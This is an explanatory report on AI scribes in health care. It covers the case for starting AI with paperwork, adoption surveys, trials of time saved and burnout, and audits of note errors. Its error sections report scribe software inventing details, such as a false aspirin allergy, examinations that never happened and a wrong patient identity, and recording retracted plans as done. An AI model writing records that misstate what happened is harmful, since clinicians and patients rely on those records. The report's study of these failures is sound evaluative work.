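# Starting AI with low-stakes paperwork, and how paperwork tools come to shape consequential decisions

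## What does it mean to start AI with low-stakes work?

Hospitals, councils, courts and immigration offices depend on written records, which take up much of their staff's day. According to *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, clinicians spend up to half of a shift at a computer, and up to half of that time documenting. Over the past few years, many of these organisations have introduced AI by using it for paperwork. Software drafts notes, summarises files and sorts incoming messages, while people still make the consequential decisions, meaning those that materially change someone's treatment, money, liberty or legal status. The reasoning is that mistakes in paperwork do little harm and are easy to fix, so staff can learn how far to trust the software before anyone uses it in consequential decisions.

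Most of the research on this approach comes from health care, where the idea predates the current software. Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, use a three-stage model from earlier work by Coiera and colleagues. In the first stage, people write their own notes with help from dictation and templates. In the second, AI turns conversations into summaries that people check. In the third, the software writes the records itself and refers only exceptions to a person. Leung and colleagues think health care has been moving into the second stage for about the past three years.

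### The tools

The best known is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note or letter. British documents call it ambient voice technology. A "draft" here means any text that an AI tool writes for a person to check and sign. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* likewise defines the scribe as producing a note for the clinician to "review, edit, and sign". Many products do more. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists functions ranging from producing a plain transcript to suggesting next steps, such as a referral. In between are writing summaries and referral letters, assigning clinical codes (standard labels for diagnoses and procedures) and filling in the health record.

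When a patient sends a message, usually through a hospital's website or app, AI software drafts a reply for a clinician to edit and send. AI is also used to summarise long records so that a clinician can read them in the minute before seeing the patient. Both uses are now fairly ordinary in the United States. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 19% of physicians said they used AI in their practice to draft replies to patients, and 28% said they used it to summarise charts.

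A triage queue is a list of people, messages or cases that software has put in order of urgency or sorted into routes. England is adding one to the NHS App, the health service's phone app for patients. Digital Health's *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding* describes it as a tool to direct patients to the most appropriate service. NHS England reports that in a first trial at one GP practice in Sussex, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% and patient satisfaction held steady. These results don't measure whether the tool sent people to the right place. Unlike the other tools, a triage queue also doesn't produce a piece of text for somebody to read and sign.

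### One consultation, from the microphone onwards

Margaret Ellis, an invented patient, is 61 and sees her GP about a sore knee. She talks about the knee for nine minutes. She also mentions in passing that she gets breathless on the stairs and has stopped one of her blood pressure tablets because it made her cough.

A phone on the desk records the conversation. So far the software only makes a copy, and only of the sound. The GP presses a swollen ankle without speaking, so the recording contains nothing about the ankle.

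Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript and labels each speaker. The software is still meant to copy, but it has to guess wherever the sound is unclear. The GP asks whether Mrs Ellis takes her other tablets, and she answers "mm-hm". Small noises like that can mean yes or no. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI documentation, found that speech recognition often gets them wrong or drops them.

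Next, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes the note from the transcript and, in some products, earlier entries in the patient's record. At this step the software chooses what to include. O'Kane and colleagues point out that transcription is a matter of fidelity to what people said, whereas deciding what is clinically relevant and what can safely be left out requires judgement. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* describes this step as extracting "key clinical details", but "key" is open to interpretation. For example, the note may or may not mention breathlessness that came up for twenty seconds in a consultation about a knee.

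The draft note can now go wrong in several ways, at rates that vary a good deal between products and studies. An omission leaves out something relevant from the conversation, such as the breathlessness. A fabrication, which many people call a hallucination, records something that never happened, such as a normal chest examination. The model can also change the meaning more subtly, for example by writing that Mrs Ellis "takes her medication irregularly". That is a defensible inference from what she said, but it loses the cough, the one detail that would prompt a doctor to change the drug instead of lecturing the patient.

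NHS England advises buyers to ask whether a product's summaries are extractive or abstractive. An extractive summary takes its content directly from the transcript, while an abstractive one combines information into something new. Extractive summaries are probably less prone to fabrication, but they still have to leave out most of the conversation. From the same transcript, the scribe may also pick a code for osteoarthritis, because the GP said "a bit of wear and tear", and write a letter to a physiotherapist, both of which involve inference too.

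The next step is sign-off, when a person accepts the draft and becomes answerable for it. The GP reads the note, perhaps corrects a date, and approves it. The software then files it in the record, which is again plain copying. Products differ in what they do with the recording and transcript, and O'Kane and colleagues note a preference for deleting both automatically where appropriate. Deletion protects privacy, but it also means nobody can later check the note against the conversation.

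People who weren't in the room will now rely on the note. The physiotherapist reads the letter. A different GP, seeing Mrs Ellis in the spring about tiredness, checks her record for clues and finds only the knee problem. A coder turns the note into entries that, in the American system, determine what the clinic can bill, and an insurer may read it when deciding whether to pay. If Mrs Ellis turns out to have heart failure and sues, a court will probably treat the note as the best evidence of what she told her doctor that day. A record-summary tool may also process the note, selecting again from what the scribe selected. Later readers see a short, fluent, signed account of a knee problem, with no sign that anything was left out.

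### Three meanings of "low-stakes"

People who call this work low-stakes can mean that the task is clerical, such as writing things down, filing or sorting. They can also mean that an error wastes a few minutes and hurts nobody, or that an error might do harm but somebody will catch it first. People often make these claims together, but they depend on different facts. Whether a task is clerical depends on job descriptions. The consequences of an error depend on the patient and on what the note gets wrong, and the chance of catching it depends on who reads the draft and how much time they have.

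Clerical work can still produce errors that are serious and hard to catch. For *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), Healthwatch England, the official body that speaks for patients, collected experiences of AI scribes. One patient reported that an AI summary, a clerical document, contained a wrong diagnosis. She called the experience "very traumatising", and a false diagnosis in a record can mislead every clinician who opens it. She noticed the error because she happened to be a health professional herself. She was then told it was a typo, a word that suits clerical work but badly misdescribes a wrong diagnosis.

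This story shows that work can be low-stakes in one sense but not in another. It is one of 44 that people volunteered, so it can't show how often that happens. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes' notes contain more or fewer inaccuracies than those clinicians write themselves.

The public seems to understand the difference reasonably well. Healthwatch England also commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, in which 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check but only 23% in a conversation about domestic abuse. The clerical task is the same in both settings, but a mistake or leak could do more harm in the second. A clear commitment from the professional to check the scribe's accuracy would make 69% more comfortable. The poll also found 45% comfortable with "recording, transcribing and summarising", but this figure doesn't separate the two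 kinds of copying from summarising, where the software chooses what to include.

### Trust, bias and creep

Calibrated trust means relying on a tool as much as its reliability on the task at hand justifies. A GP who skims an AI scribe's account of a sore throat but reads every drug dose twice has roughly calibrated trust, if doses are where the scribe tends to make mistakes. Clinicians can trust a tool too much or too little, and one who retypes every good draft is wasting it.

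Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. In *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*, Cullen (2026) argues that people were already poor at spotting someone else's mistakes under time pressure, and that automation bias makes this worse.

Scope creep happens when people start using a tool for something new without a fresh decision that it is fit for that use. It is usually judged against the product's intended purpose, which is the use its manufacturer states. It can happen without a new product or even a software update. NHS England warns that a user can unintentionally take an AI scribe beyond its intended purpose by typing an instruction. Some scope creep is already happening. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, asked GPs to describe in their own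 words what they used scribes for. Of the 216 current users whose answers they analysed, 20 described help with clinical decisions, such as suggesting possible diagnoses or cross-checking a management plan, and 8 described help with prescribing.

### How many clinicians use scribes

The figures are high, rising and hard to compare, mostly because "use" means different things in different surveys.

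The best evidence for England comes from UK-wide surveys of GPs, which disagree widely. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 GPs, 88% of them in England, in September and October 2025 and found that 40% currently used a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. About a month earlier, *Ambient AI in primary care* had put current use at 14% of 1,003 GPs. The difference is not good evidence of growth, because the two surveys recruited through different online panels. Derksen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample had too many young and male doctors, though weighting it by sex and role raised their figure only to 43%. The supplier Heidi Health claims that "one in two UK GPs" uses its scribe, but in Derksen and colleagues' sample 128 of 598 did, or about one in five. The company's figure is newer, but a gap of that size probably has more to do with how users are counted.

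Official backing has since grown. In July 2026 NHS England's Midlands region chose Heidi as its sole supplier, according to Robinson (2026), in *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*. HSJ's *NHSE region signs AI scribe deal covering 15 trusts* reports that the deployment covers 70,000 clinicians across 15 hospital and other NHS trusts and 1,239 GP practices. These are the clinicians who could use Heidi under the deal, and it will take a while to learn how many do.

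Australian figures on GPs' use of AI scribes also differ, but the reason is clearer. Wisbey (2025) reported a poll by newsGP, the news site of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, in which use rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. A survey of 1,535 GPs in May 2026 found only 18.7%. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026) compares the questions. The poll question was about scribes "in your general practice", so a doctor might have answered yes because a colleague used one, whereas the later question was whether the doctor personally used one for consulting. The lower figure is the better guide to personal use, and it is still more than double the roughly 8% that the same survey series found in October 2024.

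*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 1,744 of 2,784 US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, had adopted an ambient tool by June 2025. That figure, 62.6%, is generous because it counts every hospital in a health system that had started installing one. Surveys of individual doctors find lower rates. Doximity, an American company that surveys physicians, found that 29% used ambient listening or scribes between November 2025 and January 2026, up from 20% the previous spring. Even among more than 1,800 American clinicians who had scribes, only 32% used them in more than half of their visits, according to a study reported by Mass General Brigham.

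### The dispute

Supporters of starting with low-stakes work point to the time saved, which NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) puts at up to 2 or 3 minutes per consultation, and to the clinician who reads every draft before it is used. They argue that an organisation that begins with notes benefits now and learns how the software fails while its mistakes do little harm. Critics answer that people base decisions on notes, summaries and queues, so the software influences those decisions from its first day. Cullen adds that an uncorrected error harms the next clinician to rely on the note as well as the patient. Derksen and colleagues raise the possibility that writing the note is part of how a doctor thinks, so that handing it over changes the reasoning too. The evidence does not yet settle the dispute. As late as November 2026, Health Innovation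 West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, a page from an NHS-linked network that helps hospitals buy and use scribes, described their impact on cost and safety as "still not well understood". Few on either side deny that the work is clerical, but they disagree about how much harm an error does and whether the person who signs will find it in time.

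## Why begin with paperwork?

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), argues that medicine has already tried starting AI with decisions. The founders of medical AI in the late 1970s and early 1980s chose diagnosis because it was the most interesting problem. Their if-then rules could handle a sore throat but not a patient with five complaints and nine medications, and the effort collapsed. In Medical Economics' *Are AI scribes the first tech physicians actually like?* (2026), Wachter blames the choice of problem as well as the technology. A wrong diagnosis can kill somebody, so diagnosis was a bad place to try to win doctors over.

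Wachter argued for the opposite order in several interviews about his 2026 book, *A Giant Leap*. In Medical Economics' *The AI tool physicians actually love* (2026), he sorts possible uses of AI by how easy they are to do well and how much harm a failure would cause. Scribes are fairly easy and fairly harmless, which makes them "training wheels" for the rest. Ford, in *Is AI the Cure for Health Care's Biggest Challenges?*, reports that UCSF intends to start with scribes, then move to summaries of patients' charts, and then to help with diagnosis and treatment.

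Wachter worries most that AI will kill a patient in a widely reported case and set the field back five years. On the KevinMD podcast *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), he says that early successes build up a "reservoir of trust" that could help the field survive such a case. He compares this to Waymo, whose driverless taxis he rides about once a week. Cars first got cruise control and automatic braking, and then Waymo drove millions of miles with a person watching from the driver's seat. Its rival Cruise went out of business after one of its cars ran over a woman. The comparison is a bit generous to AI scribes, because writing notes doesn't give them practice at diagnosis the way supervised miles gave Waymo practice at driving.

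### Cheap errors and a person who already signs

The simplest argument for starting with paperwork is that a wrong note usually does less harm than a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor reads the note before anyone relies on it. Wachter adds that the job already existed. Ten years ago UCSF had human scribes, mostly students preparing for medical school, who typed while the doctor talked. So the hospital had already accepted that someone without medical training could draft a note for a doctor to check.

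Todd Schwarzinger, a partner at Cleveland Clinic Ventures, went further, telling Healthcare Dive in October 2024 that administrative tools are a safer place to start because "you're not running the risk of making clinical decisions". An episode from the University of Illinois hospital system, described in the same article, suggests that this is too simple. The hospital was testing software that drafts replies to patients' messages. A patient misspelled the name of a drug, the software listed the side effects of a different drug, and a nurse forgot to check the reply before it went out. A phone call or a second message was enough to correct the error. But the human check had failed on the first day, and the hospital's chief health information officer said the incident "almost killed the pilot". Wachter is also wary of relying too heavily on human checks, because he doubts that a doctor who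 has read 49 perfect notes will give the fiftieth full attention.

Some supporters also count consequential tasks as low-stakes paperwork. Robert Lord, a physician and executive at Vizient, which advises hospitals, includes appointment scheduling and discharge summaries among the low-risk starting points in the company's *Start small, scale smart*. Scheduling is hard to object to, but a family doctor may depend on a discharge summary to learn what the hospital found and which drugs it changed. Wessinger (2025), in *How to adopt AI in health care responsibly*, recommends automating administration first because a single error in medication guidance can do irreparable harm. Yet one of his examples is software that reads 250-page referral packets for nursing facilities and can "even automate acceptance decisions", which determine whether a facility takes a frail patient.

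Supporters also say that paperwork is easy to judge. At a 2024 health conference covered by Healthcare Dive, Greg Corrado, head of health AI at Google Research, said that a hospital can ask users about their experience or count their revisions to a draft. This is an advantage over a diagnosis, which may take months to prove right or wrong. But a revision count misses errors the reader doesn't notice, and a careless reader makes very few revisions. The count also includes changes unrelated to accuracy. At BJC HealthCare in St. Louis, many physicians saved little time because they kept rewriting accurate notes in their own style.

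### How much relief the trials found

Clinicians want help with notes now. Wachter says that about 70% of UCSF's doctors use an AI scribe and that about 90% of those users love it. Randomised trials support the claim that scribes bring immediate relief, while most claims in this area lack such evidence.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a competing scribe called Nabla, or carry on as usual. Over two months from November 2024, time spent writing each note fell 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group, with a margin of error from 1.8% to 17.2%. DAX made no clear difference. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users cut 41 seconds from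 the average note and the control group cut 18 seconds, a difference of about 23 seconds. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, though, so the time saved on a note that the software drafted may well be larger.

The physicians also filled in questionnaires on burnout, workload and exhaustion. On a burnout and working-conditions scale from 10 to 50, both scribe groups improved by nearly three points relative to the control group. These were secondary measures, and the physicians knew whether they had been given a scribe, so some of the improvement could come from the pleasure of getting a new tool. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the result.

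The University of Wisconsin trial measured burnout as a main outcome. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinician eventually gets the tool, starting at a randomly assigned time. They randomised 66 clinicians into three waves of 21 to 23, and the trial ran for 24 weeks. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 on a five-point scale, a substantial change. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, rose too little to count as a meaningful improvement.

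Clinicians in the Wisconsin trial also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (0.36 hours) on notes. Work outside working hours appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but that result lost statistical significance when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations. UW Health's announcement, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, credits the scribe with saving 30 minutes of documentation a day. That figure is closer to the after-hours result than to the more robust result for notes.

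The largest of the three studies wasn't randomised. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, followed 1,809 clinicians who received scribes at five American academic centres and 6,772 colleagues who didn't. They compared the change in each group's working time. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, but the adopters' time could still have changed for other reasons. At four of the five centres, clinicians had chosen to have a scribe.

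For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters of the scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13 fewer minutes in the record system overall. Work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly. Adopters also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, worth $167 a month in billing. Those who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation and saw one extra patient a week.

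Rotenstein and colleagues didn't measure burnout, but Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author, told Mass General Brigham that time savings this small are unlikely to account for the fall in burnout that other studies report. Rotenstein's explanation, in TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience*, is that scribes change how the working day feels, because a doctor can listen without worrying about missing a detail. That is plausible, and Wachter thinks much the same, but nobody has shown it directly.

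The weaker studies of burnout disagree with each other:

- *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. It had no control group.
- *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, found no significant change in burnout. Most participants believed they were saving hours a week, while the record system showed that even the heavy users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes.

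*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 systematic review, found 13 studies of scribes that looked at workload or burnout, and its best evidence came from the UCLA and Wisconsin trials. It pooled the burnout results, and the range of effects expected in a new setting included no benefit. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* adds a third randomised trial, a crossover study of two scribes, which also found less burnout and less time on notes. On balance, scribes probably make many clinicians' work less exhausting, and they save most of them a modest amount of time.

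None of the three main studies measured whether a scribe's note changed the decisions of the next clinician to read it, or whether patients' health changed. The UCLA physicians reported one mild adverse event and said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". The Wisconsin researchers scored the quality of the notes and the accuracy of billing codes. The closest they came to measuring a patient outcome was tracking whether patients had follow-up within two weeks, which measures use of care. They also interviewed patients, who described more attentive clinicians and clearer notes, but only 20 of the 856 invited took part.

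### Learning to run AI, and being able to stop

Lord's main argument is that a hospital can find out from AI appointment scheduling, rather than from a surgical robot, that it lacks cybersecurity, staff training or a committee able to say no. Wachter makes a similar point in Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), where he says the early stages are for learning lessons as well as winning doctors' support. Hospitals have plenty to learn. For example, AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, advises them to define what counts as an AI-related safety event and to give staff a way to report one.

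Wisconsin shows that hospitals can learn from starting with paperwork. Afshar and Baumann point out that the supplier can change the scribe without notice, so clinicians may be using a different product in week 15 than in week 2. Their team therefore tracks documentation and usage figures over rolling two-week periods and investigates any sudden shift. A hospital would need to monitor a diagnostic tool the same way, and it is better to learn how on notes. But Wachter worries that many hospitals will simply turn on whatever Epic builds next, and those hospitals may learn little from doing so.

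The last argument is that doctors can go back to typing if the scribe doesn't work well. Wachter isn't much worried that they will lose the ability to proofread a note, but he cites a study in which experienced gastroenterologists used AI for three months to spot precancerous growths and then found fewer of them without it. Trainees are a harder case, and he suggests they might write fifty notes themselves before getting a scribe.

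In practice, the step gets harder to reverse as it succeeds. Wachter says UCSF might lose "a fair number of doctors" if it switched off its AI scribes. In Wisconsin, nearly all of the ten clinicians researchers interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the software were removed. The hospital has also reduced the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35 and cut $2 million from its budget based on the savings. It could still turn the software off, but it would need the money and people to replace it.

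### The case for decision tools

Supporters of starting with paperwork often concede that the larger benefits lie elsewhere. Wachter calls the scribe "a single, it's not a home run", and says the home run is software that helps doctors choose the right diagnosis, test and treatment. If he is right, every year spent on notes delays help for patients who would have benefited from better decisions. Daniel Yang, a vice president at the health system Kaiser Permanente, said on a conference panel reported by Healthcare Dive that an algorithm there helps save 500 lives a year by flagging patients whose condition is about to worsen, a far larger benefit than anyone claims for a scribe.

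Researchers have also tested some decision tools on outcomes that matter to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening among about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although chance could explain that difference. Interim results had already shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, a much larger proportional reduction in staff work than any of the scribes achieved.

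This is much better evidence about patients than anyone has for scribes, but it doesn't show that a typical hospital should have started with diagnosis. Screening involves one narrow question about one kind of image, and researchers can follow the women until missed cancers appear. Many clinical decisions are messier, and the tools that failed in the 1980s were for general diagnosis. Still, the trial weakens the argument that decision tools must wait until paperwork tools have made people willing to consider them. Screening had some of the advantages that supporters claim for notes, including a radiologist who remains responsible and results that somebody can check. Those advantages seem to matter more than whether the task is administrative.

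### Did "low-risk" lower the bar?

The timing suggests that it did. Most American hospitals using Epic had adopted an ambient tool by June 2025, several months before *NEJM AI* published the UCLA and Wisconsin trials. *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, an early version of the UCLA paper, describes adoption as "swift and widespread" at a time when no randomised trial had examined the effects. UCLA Health says that health systems often adopt scribes without rigorous evaluation of whether they are effective or safe.

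Silicon Valley Bank found that companies making administrative AI for health care had also raised more money so far in 2024 than those making clinical AI, $2.4 billion compared with $1.8 billion. Healthcare Dive's report attributes the gap to lower regulatory and institutional hurdles for administrative tools.

Even the Wisconsin team, which took more care than most, ran its trial after the hospital had decided to buy the scribe. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the study qualified for a faster ethics review as posing "no more than minimal risk" because the hospital was buying the licences regardless of the trial. That judgement is reasonable for the research, which added little to the risk patients would have faced anyway, but it doesn't show whether the scribe itself is safe.

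The label can't be the whole explanation, because exhausted doctors asked for scribes and hospitals compete for doctors. The label also didn't stop Majid Afshar, who led the Wisconsin trial, from insisting that a scribe needs a trial to prove it works, just as a new drug does.

The label probably had more effect on what researchers looked for. If everyone assumes that errors in notes are harmless, researchers have little reason to design a trial that could detect harm. In an editorial quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, Kaiser Permanente researchers complain that the evidence on scribes covers the outcomes "that are easiest to count", such as minutes and billing.

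Small trials can't fill the gap because they can miss rare harms. The UCLA physicians used a scribe in roughly 15,000 visits and reported no serious harm. Even if they had noticed and reported every case, that result would be compatible with serious harm in as many as one visit in 5,000. The true rate may be far lower, and it may be lower than the rate for notes that tired doctors type themselves, but hospitals bought scribes without finding out.

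## How often are AI-drafted notes wrong, and in what way?

Estimates of how many AI-drafted notes contain errors range from about one in twenty to nearly all. The lowest estimate counts only errors that the doctor thought could seriously harm the patient, while the highest counts anything a reviewer might want to fix before filing the note, including a true sentence under the wrong heading. A detailed audit of recent products found that about one note in three contained mistakes that were hard to dispute.

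### An audit of three products

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. None involved real patients. In 57, British clinicians talked to actors, and another 45 were simulated American clinic visits. Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes. About four-fifths of the notes date from August 2026 and the rest from June.

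AI models did most of the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for one known kind of error in each of eleven passes and for anything else in the other. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then checked each of these against the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject an alleged error if they could defend doing so or were in doubt. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 alleged errors, about one in ten of those reviewed.

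At least one of those errors appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (margin of error 27.0% to 35.6%). The 618 errors include many duplicates, because different searches often found the same mistake, and the number of distinct errors is probably closer to 265. Scribe A had at least one error in 21% of its notes, and the other two products had at least one in just over 40% of theirs. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because Scribe A received a written transcript while the others worked from audio. Scribe A also produced half the notes, so counting the three products equally would raise the overall figure to about 35%.

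Two clinicians checked samples of the alleged errors without knowing which ones the AI reviewers had accepted. One, an author of the study, agreed that 20 of 21 accepted errors were real, and the other, who had no part in the study, agreed that all 12 she saw were. This suggests that few of the accepted errors were false alarms, but the clinicians also agreed with all 13 of the rejected errors in their samples. The AI reviewers may have rejected real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when somebody shows them a possible mistake.

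The test put the scribes at a disadvantage because none of them had access to a patient record. A scribe inside a hospital's own system would often have the patient's name, sex and date of visit. Without the errors about identity and dates, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in buyers worrying about accuracy. They have published every accepted error with the matching evidence from the transcript, so anyone can check their judgement, but they withheld the notes themselves and the products' names.

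### What the errors look like

These examples all come from the audit by Fox and colleagues.

| Type of error | What happened in the consultation | What the note contained |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | The advice that followed, but no diagnosis |
| Fabrication | A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies | A definite allergy to aspirin |
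| Wrong drug | The patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Retracted plan recorded as done | The clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead | "Thumb spica applied" (a spica is a splint) |
| History written up as examination | The clinician explained on the phone that an examination wasn't possible | A physical examination section describing the patient's rash |

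The false aspirin allergy may be the most dangerous of these. Doctors give aspirin early when they suspect a heart attack, and a doctor who believed the note might withhold it.

Mistakes about drugs and allergies were the largest group, at 111 of the 618 findings. In one consultation the doctor prescribed up to two 500mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. The next largest group, at 93, was invented details of identity. A patient who introduced himself as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman", and another, whose name was inaudible, became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. These errors matter, even though they are easy to correct, because all three products filled a gap in the recording with a made-up detail that looks the same on the page as one the patient supplied.

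A more serious error is recording findings from examinations that never took place. Scribes B and C produced 42 such findings from 10 telephone consultations. A later doctor will treat "no swelling" very differently if a colleague felt the joint than if the patient mentioned it on the phone, but the note doesn't distinguish between the two.

Some categories rest on little evidence. The splint is the only retracted plan in the audit, although two products got it wrong independently. Notes more often recorded a plan as already carried out, and this error occurred with all three products. For example, one note recorded an ECG (a heart tracing) as done in clinic that day when the patient still had to book it with reception.

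Omissions are probably more common than the audit suggests. They made up 23% of its accepted errors, but between 54% and 86% of errors in three earlier studies cited by Fox and colleagues (by Biro, Anderson, Kernberg and their colleagues). The difference is largely due to how the audit reviewed alleged errors. Its AI reviewers accepted 25% of alleged fabrications but only 6% of alleged omissions. A reviewer can check whether the note invented something by searching the transcript, but whether a missing remark belonged in the note is a matter of opinion, and these reviewers were told to reject anything debatable. They also rejected some omissions because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a hurried reader might not look.

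AI models are also fairly bad at noticing omissions. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues tested AI checkers on notes known to be missing a particular fact. With ordinary instructions, the checkers distinguished these notes from complete ones barely better than chance, though they were good at spotting added or altered content. The best method caught 37% of the notes with an omission while wrongly flagging 6% of the complete ones. If omissions really are the most common error, a hospital that relies on software to check its AI scribe will mostly catch the less common kinds.

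### How the same notes can score 28% or 97%

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their own strictness affected the result. They had Claude Opus 5 re-review 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 alleged errors. The model and the evidence were the same, but the model was now told to accept an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. The share of alleged errors it accepted rose from 9% to 79%, and the share of notes with at least one accepted error rose from 28% to 97%.

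The largest changes were in complaints about faults that are real but excusable. The reviewers accepted 4% of complaints about text under the wrong heading when given the original instruction, while the model accepted 88% when given the new one. Almost anyone would move a misplaced sentence if asked, but could also defend leaving it where it was.

The "one note in three" figure also depends heavily on which company's model did the reviewing. With the original, strict instruction, GPT-5.5 working alone found an error in 55% of the same notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5. Automated reviewers and clinicians can also differ. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study, by Bergman and colleagues, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes and clinicians working without help found them in 6.2% of the same notes.

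The 97% figure doesn't help a hospital much in choosing a scribe, because most notes written by people would probably fail the same test. The 28% figure is more useful, but it is probably too low even for errors that matter. The clinicians thought every rejected error they saw was genuine, and the AI had rated them all as highly important. Thirteen cases are too few to show how many serious errors the audit missed, but they are enough to make "one in three" a cautious estimate for these products on these recordings. A supplier that advertises a much lower rate should have to explain what it counted.

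### What doctors found in their own drafts

The doctor who was in the room knows things that no transcript shows, such as Mrs Ellis's swollen ankle. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of their own drafts for errors.

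The physicians found an omission in 18% of the drafts and a fabrication in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe got something from the conversation wrong or attributed it to the wrong person. About two-thirds of the drafts had no problem. The physicians also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, and 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that scored 4 or 5. One of these errors was a statement that the patient had diabetes. Another was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had never proposed.

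The scribe wrote 7,545 notes during the two months. If the 5.3% rate in the rated drafts was typical, about 400 notes reached a physician with an error that could have done serious harm.

The sample may not have been typical, because the physicians had volunteered to try the scribe and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the hospital requested. They usually rated the drafts a few hours after the visit, from memory and without a transcript, and could report only the errors they noticed. Even so, their figure for omissions is close to the one from the later audit, in which 15.4% of notes had an accepted omission. The studies used such different methods that the agreement may be a coincidence.

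In the August 2025 survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% of the 141 British GPs who used AI scribes said they saw errors often or always. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, but 14% thought them significant to critical. Yet 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones. These answers are compatible, because a long, tidy note with one wrong detail can seem better than the three abbreviated lines a GP might otherwise have typed. However, these GPs were early adopters, and nobody independently checked their notes.

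The survey is more useful for showing when scribes fail. GP users most often reported extra errors when several people were talking (38%), when the patient had a complicated history (35%) and when the patient's first language wasn't English (31%). Around a fifth named speech impairments. If the GPs are right, the average error rate understates how often notes are wrong for patients whose histories are already hard to record. One patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the AI-generated notes matched neither their recollection nor what they had meant to say.

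### Ontario's twenty approved scribes

Ontario tested AI scribes before recommending them to doctors, which many health systems did not do, but it gave the results very little weight. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes the process. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits. The bidders ran the recordings through their software and returned the notes, which medical professionals marked.

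All 20 products that Supply Ontario approved had made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine added something that nobody had discussed, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two visits.

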